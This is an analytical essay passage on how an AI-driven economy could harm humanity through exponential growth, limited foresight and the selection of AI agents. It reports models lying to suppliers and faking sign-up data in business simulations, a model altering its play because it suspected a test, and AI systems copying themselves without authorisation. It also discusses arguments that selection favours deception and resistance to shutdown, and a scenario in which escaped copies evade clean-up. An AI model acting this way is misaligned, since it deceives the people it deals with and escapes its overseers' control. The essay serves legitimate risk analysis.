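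Arnscheidt and Rothman think that human societies may be vulnerable in the same way, but neither of their models includes a human society. People adapt mostly through buildings, crops and laws, which change much faster than genes. If moving food production indoors took thirty years, people could keep up with losing farmland over three centuries. If they lost it over ten years, most of them would go hungry, even if everyone knew what to build.

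### How quickly an automated economy could double

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how quickly robots could multiply once they can do all physical work, including building more robots. One calculation uses American manufacturing, which each year produces output worth about half its physical capital. If all of that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night under better management might shorten that to one year.

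The second calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but new factories take time and money to build, so Forethought raises the estimate to one to two years. Replacing paid engineers with AI lowers that to about one year. Overall, the note gives a more cautious estimate of a few years per doubling at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

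Forethought thinks doublings might eventually take days or weeks, partly because fruit flies and rats can multiply that fast. The analogy is weak because flies and rats eat food that other organisms made, while the machines would have to mine, refine and manufacture everything they needed.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots replace all the workers, that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. Output then doubles about once a year. If people instead consume half of the output, doubling takes 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. In his model, electricity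 generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two years to double again.

Energy is the tightest physical bottleneck. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder finds that a solar power industry using current technology needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. An economy powered by current solar panels could double about every 17 months, compared with about every 7 months for one that kept today's mix of fuels. Thin, short-lived panels might eventually allow energy supply to double within weeks, but some of the technology is not yet used on a large scale.

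Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal would last much longer, and Binder expects its climate effects to limit its use before scarcity does. The fossil fuel resources he lists contain at least 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon, about 24 times Rothman's critical size, though only part of it would enter the ocean. Climate damage can limit coal use only if somebody decides to stop burning it or the damage starts to impair the machines.

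Critics name other bottlenecks. In the discussion of *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, the longer version of Binder's calculation, one reader doubts that chip production could double every year, because the industry is complex and its lead times are long. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital required, but admits he hasn't studied the problem in detail. Another reader points out that four hours of battery storage can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agrees. A third worries about gold and silver, which would become enormously expensive if they had to come from ordinary rock. A fourth asks who would buy all the goods. Other readers answer that factories can supply one another, or two sides in an arms race, even if consumer demand doesn't grow.

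Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds a bottleneck in the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears robots need to turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. Current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some thirty times current production, and Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. Production across all types of robot has been doubling about every three years.

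Vasco Grilo makes a broader criticism when introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder replies that economists who make such forecasts implicitly assume automation will remain incomplete, which is a claim about technology.

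Energy use has historically doubled about every thirty years. The named bottlenecks are better reasons to expect doublings every few years than to expect that historical pace. Even an AI economy that doubled only every five years could change the planet within a human lifetime.

### A worked example: waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the electricity use of data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projects that it will roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Demand from data centres rose by 17 percent in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

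The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. To release 1 percent of that as extra heat, or 1,200 terawatts, data centres would have to double their power use about 14 times:

$$\log_2\frac{1{,}200}{0.055}\approx 14.4.$$

Humans use about 18 terawatts in total, only six doublings short of the same level. How long those doublings take depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Time per doubling | Data centres reach 1 percent after | All energy use reaches 1 percent after |
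|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 430 years | 180 years |
| 5 years | 72 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 29 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 14 years | 6 years |

One percent would warm the planet but would not end human life. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about a quarter of 1 percent, or 0.6°C, to radiate away the extra energy. Feedbacks such as increased water vapour might raise this to around 2°C. Ten times as much heat would mean about 6°C before feedbacks, and with feedbacks included, many regions could become too hot for people to live outdoors. Reaching that level takes 3.3 more doublings, which is 17 years at one doubling every five years, or a little over three years at one a year.

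This calculation is not a forecast. After about eight doublings, data centres would use as much energy as the whole world does now, and shortages of money, chips, power lines or customers could stop the growth long before that. Any steady growth rate leads to absurd results if it continues for long enough. According to the blog Do the Math, energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would equal the output of the sun within 1,400 years. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away. At one doubling a year, the problem would arise within the lifetime of a power station instead of centuries from now.

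Fossil and nuclear power add heat to the planet. Solar panels add little, because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. By Binder's figures, panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, so supplying 1,200 terawatts would take a fifth of that land, an area about the size of Africa. An economy that ran on solar power could therefore deprive people of farmland long before it made the planet too hot for them.

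### Less time to react

Correcting side effects only after they appear works badly when the damage grows exponentially. Suppose that it doubles every $D$ years, and that stopping it takes $L$ years from the moment somebody decides to act. To stop at the danger level, they have to decide when the damage is still only

$$2^{-L/D}$$

of that level. If $L$ is ten years and the damage doubles every five, they can wait until it reaches a quarter of the danger level. If it doubles every year, they have to act at less than a thousandth. Take 12,000 terawatts of waste heat, the ten percent case, as the danger level. A thousandth of it is about 12 terawatts, less than people use already, so the decision would be overdue before the growth had started.

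Fast change makes forecasts more necessary but harder to check. Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. If the results take ten years to appear, a twenty-year transformation allows two comparisons. Forecasters would also be predicting conditions nobody had observed, which tests how far ahead AI agents can forecast.

Some mistakes have longer-lasting effects than others. Waste heat stops accumulating when the machines stop, although the warmed oceans would take much longer to cool. In Rothman's model, an ocean takes tens of thousands of years to recover once carbon has pushed it past its threshold. A planner who reacts late may still be able to limit the damage from heat, but possibly not from carbon.

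The same technology could shorten the reaction time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession but also create opportunities to improve collective decision-making. If $L$ shrinks as fast as $D$, the ratio $L/D$ stays the same, and people get as much warning as before, measured in doublings. Robots that can double the number of factories in a year could also build shelters and indoor farms at that pace. But some delays wouldn't shrink, such as the decades the ocean takes to show the full warming from heat already added. The faster response would also be available to the people who direct the robots, and in an economy that no longer needs human workers, they might not be the people in danger.

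## How far ahead can AI agents see?

The automated chemical firm in the earlier example would need three kinds of foresight. Before it builds a plant, it has to predict whether its own plan will work (planning). It also has to predict events outside its control, such as next year's gas price or the path of a storm (forecasting). To avoid killing people with its leak, it would have to consider where the leaked gas goes even though no customer, owner or regulator has asked. This is side-effect awareness, which here means noticing diffuse harm to others that an agent's instructions don't mention. Of the three, it matters most for side-effect extinction, and researchers have measured it least.

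### Planning on well-defined tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long human experts take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which of them an AI agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert takes on the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds at 80 percent of 10-hour tasks.

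*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

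The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is only four months of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's newest tasks are longer than 30 minutes, but most of their human times are estimates.

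METR stresses that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work alone. An agent with a one-week horizon therefore can't necessarily see a week ahead. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem. An agent can do this by trial and error, which takes memory and persistence but not much foresight. Trial and error can't be relied on to prevent extinction, because there is no second attempt after a failure.

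Agents also do worse on ordinary work, which depends on context that nobody has written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with internal data published by OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam put the real-world horizon at 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But the conversion alone can't explain a factor of 33, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

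Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Even the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities fell short.

### Planning a business over a year

Running a business comes closer to what agents in an AI economy would do. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in commerce, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Sales vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model's score is its final bank balance.

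In the original Vending-Bench, The Decoder reported, every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which it rarely recovered. The best models now work steadily through the whole year. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 over five runs, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

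The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. If both trends continued, models would need almost five years to reach the human estimate, and METR's horizon would grow more than 60,000-fold in that time. Neither trend has to continue, but the contrast shows how much a projection of AI planning depends on the measure used.

Much of the skill in these simulations is also learning from results. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a similar test, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview led the models with downloadable weights and learned the most as the simulation went on, bargaining prices down over repeated orders. A firm can learn to bargain this way because a bad price costs it a little money and it can order again the next week.

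Andon Labs has also tested agents in the real economy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how one such machine grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each founded five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results, which came out in December 2026. All 15 businesses lost money:

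| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and turning customers away. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it rejected a Santa actor who was available in time. Claude Fable 5.2 sold steadily but spent too much on advertising. It turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with a typical 4 percent for businesses run by people. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, so the losses are weak evidence about planning over months.

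### Forecasting events in the world

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Organisers often grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

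In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of forecasts by AI models and people. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, where lower is better. The best model at the time, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, ahead of the general public. The institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best of them are probably not far behind now.

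But a good tournament score says little about rare disasters. If the true probability of an event is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected penalty for the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big]=(q-p)^2.$$

A forecaster who assigns zero probability to a disaster with a 1 percent chance loses only 0.0001 on that question, which is 1/200 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. A system could therefore rank first while ignoring every risk of this size. Most tournament questions also resolve within months, because organisers need outcomes to score the forecasts.

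Forecasting of physical events has also advanced quickly. In 2025 Google DeepMind released a hurricane model whose predictions of where storms would go were among the most accurate available that season.

Hurricanes suit this method unusually well. Google DeepMind could train the model on decades of weather data and thousands of past storms. Satellites and aircraft measure each new storm closely, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change the storm's course. None of this would hold for the first automated economy to threaten a planet's climate or food supply.

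### Noticing harm that nobody asked about

In a forecasting tournament, the person who writes the question has already identified what to predict. A model asked whether a certain gas will harm people within twenty years can search for evidence, but an agent told to make the gas cheaply has to think to ask whether it is harmful.

Few published tests measure whether agents do this. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small simulated worlds by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, included an early one. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal, with a box in the way. On the shortest route it pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route left the box movable. The agent's reward counted only the steps and the goal, but a score hidden from the agent also counted the damage. Both learning algorithms the researchers tried took the short route. These simple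 agents had no way of knowing that a stuck box might matter to anyone. Today's language models have read about pollution and irreversible damage, so they might well do better, but a box in a corner is also far easier to notice than a gas spreading through the atmosphere.

The business simulations provide some indirect evidence. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a new supplier that the current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to pull. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only when the model had the true figure in front of it or had plainly made the number up, because models often misremember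 prices.

These models could predict how a supplier would react and profit from it. But each harm fell on somebody the agent was already dealing with, so the results don't show whether an agent would notice damage to people it never meets. In the test with real businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. The refusal shows some awareness of rules, but entering a false birth date is something the agent does directly, so recognizing the problem doesn't require tracing effects through an ecosystem.

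METR's tests of judgement may be the best available proxy for how well agents find side effects, since neither task can be checked automatically. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend.

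Side-effect awareness may lag because it is hard to train. Developers made much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. No training run can wait twenty years to see whether an action causes harm. Developers could train models on past cases or simulations instead, but they would then be rewarding them for finding harms that someone already knew about.

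Better tests would face another difficulty, because models often recognise them. Claude Fable 5.2 spent its simulated year as a vending operator suspecting that it was in a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. It remembered details of the research paper behind the simulation and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. A model that expects traps would probably also look for the hidden victim in a side-effect test, and so seem more attentive than it would be at work. The opposite error is worse, because an agent in a real economy might ignore early signs of damage if it took them for part of a test.

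### Why a capable predictor can miss a side effect

People often give chaos as the reason that prediction must fail. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $\epsilon_0$ doubles every $T$ days, it reaches a size $E$, at which the forecast is useless, after

$$t = T\log_2\frac{E}{\epsilon_0}$$

days. With $T$ at two days, roughly right for large weather systems, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by less than a week. Intelligence can't remove this limit, because the missing information is in the starting conditions.

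However, chaos is less of an obstacle to predicting an extinction than it seems. It makes the weather on a given day much harder to predict than averages over decades. The earlier estimate of warming from waste heat required only the balance of energy in and out, not a weather forecast. Chaos matters more if a system might jump abruptly from one state to another, because a small error can then change whether the forecast includes the jump.

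Missing measurements can hide even a slow and simple harm. Suppose that the chemical firm's gas builds up by one part per trillion each year and that the best instruments cannot detect less than 50 parts per trillion. For fifty years, no air measurement would show the gas. An agent could calculate the build-up from its own production records if they included the leak. Otherwise, even a better model could not find the leak by reanalysing the air data, and somebody would have to install a more sensitive instrument before there was any reason to suspect a problem.

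The effects of new substances are hard to predict for another reason, which is that there are no past cases to learn from. An economy that used 10,000 chemicals would have about 50 million pairs that might react, and a laboratory testing a thousand pairs a day would need 137 years to test them all. AI agents could shorten the list by calculating which reactions are plausible. Human chemists discovered the harm done by some refrigerants decades after companies began selling them, although they could have worked out the relevant chemistry earlier. Human experts have little time to check unlikely dangers, and millions of AI agents could check far more of them. The agents would still have to know what to look for, and they couldn't tell from a reaction in a test tube what a substance does in the upper atmosphere or inside an embryo.

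The behavior of other agents that also make predictions may be the hardest thing for an AI agent to predict. Suppose that 1,000 automated firms share a lake that can safely absorb the waste of 100 of them, and that all run copies of the same model. If the model predicts that few firms will discharge waste, every firm decides it is safe to discharge, and the waste exceeds what the lake can absorb. If it predicts that many will, none does. Both forecasts prove wrong because all the firms act on them, however good the model is. The firms could instead discharge at random, each with a 10 percent chance, but the total would then exceed the limit nearly half the time. With a 7 percent chance, it would almost never do so. To choose 7 percent, though, the firms have to know the limit, the number of firms and that the others are using the same rule.

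Competition among even a few agents complicates planning. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol made $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it operated alone. Shared customers and price wars account for at least part of the drop, so it doesn't measure only how hard rivals are to predict.

### How much foresight to assume

Unlike cyanobacteria, today's agents can represent a future outcome and change their plan because of it. They can complete well-defined digital tasks that would take a human about a week. They can also keep a simulated business profitable for a year, though they earn much less than a good human strategy would. The best agents are probably close to the best human forecasters at answering questions that someone else has written.

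Even today, ignorance would be a poor explanation for an AI agent causing a harm that scientists already understand. When asked, leading models can explain why waste heat warms a planet or what happens to people when solar panels replace farmland. It is much less certain that an agent would raise the subject while ordering the panels, and nobody has good evidence that agents can discover an unfamiliar planetary harm in advance.

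Writers who expect future AI systems to have much greater foresight usually extrapolate from AI's growing abilities. At one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's time horizon would grow from a week of human work to a year in about 20 months. Expecting this growth to bring reliable warnings of side effects means assuming that skill on tasks with quick, checkable results carries over to predicting harms whose results are slow and disputed. Recent progress on METR's judgement tasks gives this assumption some support, but the gap between benchmark tasks and real work suggests that the skill carries over incompletely.

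One also has to assume that agents will use their ability to forecast on the right question. Forecasting takes computing time, and a chemical firm has an obvious reason to forecast next month's sales but much less reason to find out where the gas goes.

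## Are AI agents shaped by natural selection or by deliberate choice?

How an AI agent is selected to run a chemical firm partly determines whether it checks where the firm's gas goes. If owners keep the agent that earns the most and copy it to their other plants, agents that spend money investigating distant harms will tend to be replaced. If owners, customers and regulators insist on agents that check for such harms, careful agents will spread instead. Some researchers expect competition to select AI agents much as natural selection acted on bacteria, while others think people choose AI systems roughly as they choose which dogs to breed.

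### From competition to selfishness

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the best-known argument for natural selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that the AI industry meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI agents vary because companies give them different tasks, goals and limits. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. Agents inherit traits because developers build on earlier systems and copy successful rivals. Some agents spread further than others because companies adopt whatever works best.

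Hendrycks then argues that selfish agents will spread furthest. An agent that is willing to break the law doesn't have to break it often. It can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and it has extra options when a crime would pay. If $S$ is the set of actions open to the law-abiding agent, $W$ the larger set open to its rival, and $\pi(a)$ the profit from an action $a$, then

$$\max_{a\in W}\pi(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in S}\pi(a)\quad\text{whenever } S\subseteq W.$$

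He expects deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown to give AIs an advantage in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without ill will. For instance, it might help people build successors that are smarter but harder to understand, which leaves people with less control over AI.

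Evolution also produces altruism, but mostly towards relatives or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind would protect humans from far more capable AIs. He also thinks a few careful developers can't prevent the problem, because less altruistic agents built by others will outcompete theirs.

Selection could work quickly on software because its effect depends on the number of generations, not years. Hendrycks imagines AIs revising their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In the earlier example, the bacterial strain with a 1 percent advantage needed about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. At one generation an hour, that would take two months. But if each generation is a new model from a large developer, which takes months to build, the same change would take centuries.

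The inequality above leaves out how other people respond. A bank might lend only to firms whose agents reliably obey the law, and customers might avoid a firm whose agent has a reputation for cheating. The law-abiding agent could then earn more because of its limits. People's preferences are part of the environment in which agents compete, and the main reply to Hendrycks builds on this.

### Selection by people who can plan

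Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The conditions are minimal and apply no matter who or what decides which variants reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to show that natural selection applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

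Boudry and Friederich describe the difference between natural selection and AI development with a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring get their traits from a few parents, changes are mostly small, and nobody chooses which variants survive. AI engineers can replace a whole design at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Companies also borrow from one another's products, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to people's decisions about which systems to release and which to drop.

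People decide which AI systems to copy and by what standard. This is controlled breeding, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. When AI systems copy themselves without any human decision, they have "gone feral", and uncontrolled evolution can begin.

Controlled breeding isn't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. Competition might also push breeders to select for the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich answer this second worry by pointing to aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

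Aviation is a good counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes safety. It is a weaker guide to the risk of human extinction as a side effect, because a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, while the chemical firm's gas kills people who may never have bought anything from it. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an accident can harm neighbours as well as customers, but neighbours depend on regulation and liability for protection. In an AI economy, firms might sell mainly to other automated firms, and it is unclear who would enforce the rules that protect humans.

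Extinction as a side effect also doesn't require selfish agents, because an obedient agent could run the leaking process exactly as its owner asked. Boudry and Friederich's argument gives us reason to think AI is less likely to evolve a drive to dominate, but a much weaker reason to think it won't be indifferent. Breeders can produce indifferent agents just by never selecting against indifference.

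### What Boudry and Friederich concede

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Engineers can list the limited number of ways a reactor can fail and guard against them, but general-purpose AI could cause harm in so many ways that regulators may not identify them all in advance.

AI systems are also opaque, even to the people who build them. Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding before genetics, when farmers selected plants and animals without knowing how inheritance worked. Sometimes this went wrong, as when potato varieties became poisonous. They argue that selection by people who understand little is still not blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right, but the poisonous potatoes are a worrying example of a side effect that breeders had not selected for and had no reliable way to predict.

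An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness would already have to be selfish, so such deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. They add that deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich make their largest concession about AIs whose copying humans no longer control. They agree with Hendrycks that if such systems competed with each other for computing power and money, the result could gravely endanger human societies. But they think advanced AIs might direct their own evolution, and ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as blind selection. AIs that directed their own evolution would use foresight to serve their own goals, so humans could still lose control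 of AI's development and be no safer than under natural selection.

### What training selects

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, points out that selection in AI development acts on different things from selection in nature. An organism survives and reproduces as a whole, or it doesn't. AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The simplest version of the method, gradient descent, repeats the step

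$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss (a measure of the model's errors on its training tasks) and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Ordinarily, $L$ contains nothing about whether the model survives or makes copies of itself. Even a bad intermediate version helps, because the next step starts from it, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing to later generations.

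Drexler concludes that AI systems don't acquire an animal's drive to survive by default. They can still imitate that drive, because language models learn from text written by people who want to live and gain power. He expects imitated patterns to be easier to change than instincts. He worries more that people will select AI systems for being pleasing, with catastrophic results. Social media companies have done something similar by optimising their feeds for engagement, which he blames for addiction and polarisation.

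But the formula describes only how a model learns. Companies decide which models to keep partly by revenue. Drexler warns in a note that economic pressure on AI systems and corporations could also lead to self-preserving behaviour. In an AI economy, a bankrupt firm disappears as a whole, much as an organism does.

Whether this kind of selection builds up over time depends on how closely new firms resemble old ones. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that competition among human corporations doesn't add up to much evolution. A company gets much of its character from its top executives, who can't divide in two when the company creates a spin-off. Suppose that each new firm inherits half of whatever made its parent unusual. After four generations, only

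$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=\tfrac1{16}$$

of the original difference remains. Automated firms could copy their managers exactly, and then almost all of it would remain. They could therefore evolve much more readily than human firms, even if the models inside them learn in the way that Drexler describes.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, which correspond to controlled breeding, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to uncontrolled evolution.

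One example of uncontrolled evolution in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry explains that such systems have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and evolutionary arms races. Nobody programmed these behaviors, although researchers kept the programs safely confined.

Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving in the same direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of AI coding agents, picks one, and uses a language model to write a modified version. It then tests the new agent and keeps it as a possible parent if it does well. Boudry objects that people wrote the coding tests, so they still decide what counts as success. He is right that this is breeding, but people control it only indirectly, because they choose the test and let the system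 find whatever passes it.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that animal domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which hardly affect how easy a cow is to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets people control AI. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can spend money and run factories.

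Selection is also spread across many people. Anyone can download and modify a model with open weights. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform might later select for engagement, or a criminal for the ability to get past filters. Boudry points out that thousands of independent breeders also created the many kinds of dogs and crops, and that selection by people with bad aims is still not blind. He compares it to the tobacco industry, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. The comparison supports his claim that such selection isn't blind, but tobacco also caused mass death as a by-product of selling something, and it made no difference to the victims that people, rather than natural selection, had designed the product.

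Boudry argues in a letter to PNAS that Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to dangerous evolution. He writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone doesn't make AIs selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls copying.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that controlled breeding can also go wrong. Breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A short calculation shows how large the gap can be. If a system fails with probability $p$ each time, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5 percent when

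$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A system that passes 10,000 tests could still have a failure rate of one in 3,300, which would mean about 300 failures a day at a million daily uses. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they can't do for a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders always worked from outward traits, and for thousands of years they knew no genetics. Their mistakes did limited harm, however. A dangerous dog might kill a few people, but its owner could then stop breeding from it. If thousands of chemical plants ran copies of the same agent, a hidden fault would be in all of them at once.

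The two sides also disagree about how much caution is reasonable. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that excessive caution can also kill people. His main example is opposition to nuclear power, which he blames for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. But he takes irreversible catastrophes more seriously, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. In experiments that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation.

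### If AI systems escaped

If AI systems began copying themselves outside human control, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a million copies have escaped, and one in 10,000 has a change that helps it hide. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 50 percent of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The ratio of hidden to ordinary copies grows fifty-fold with each clean-up. Hidden copies make up about 0.5 percent of the population after one clean-up, 20 percent after two and 93 percent after three.

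Boudry agrees that escaped AI systems would be hard to eradicate, but he doubts they would kill everyone. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The parasite comparison works only as long as the AIs depend on people, because a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them. Cyanobacteria, for example, could survive without the anaerobes they poisoned. Boudry also mentions that humans wiped out many large animals, but he thinks escaped AIs would differ because they would have to compete with well-behaved AIs. The well-behaved AIs would have to keep pace with the escaped ones.

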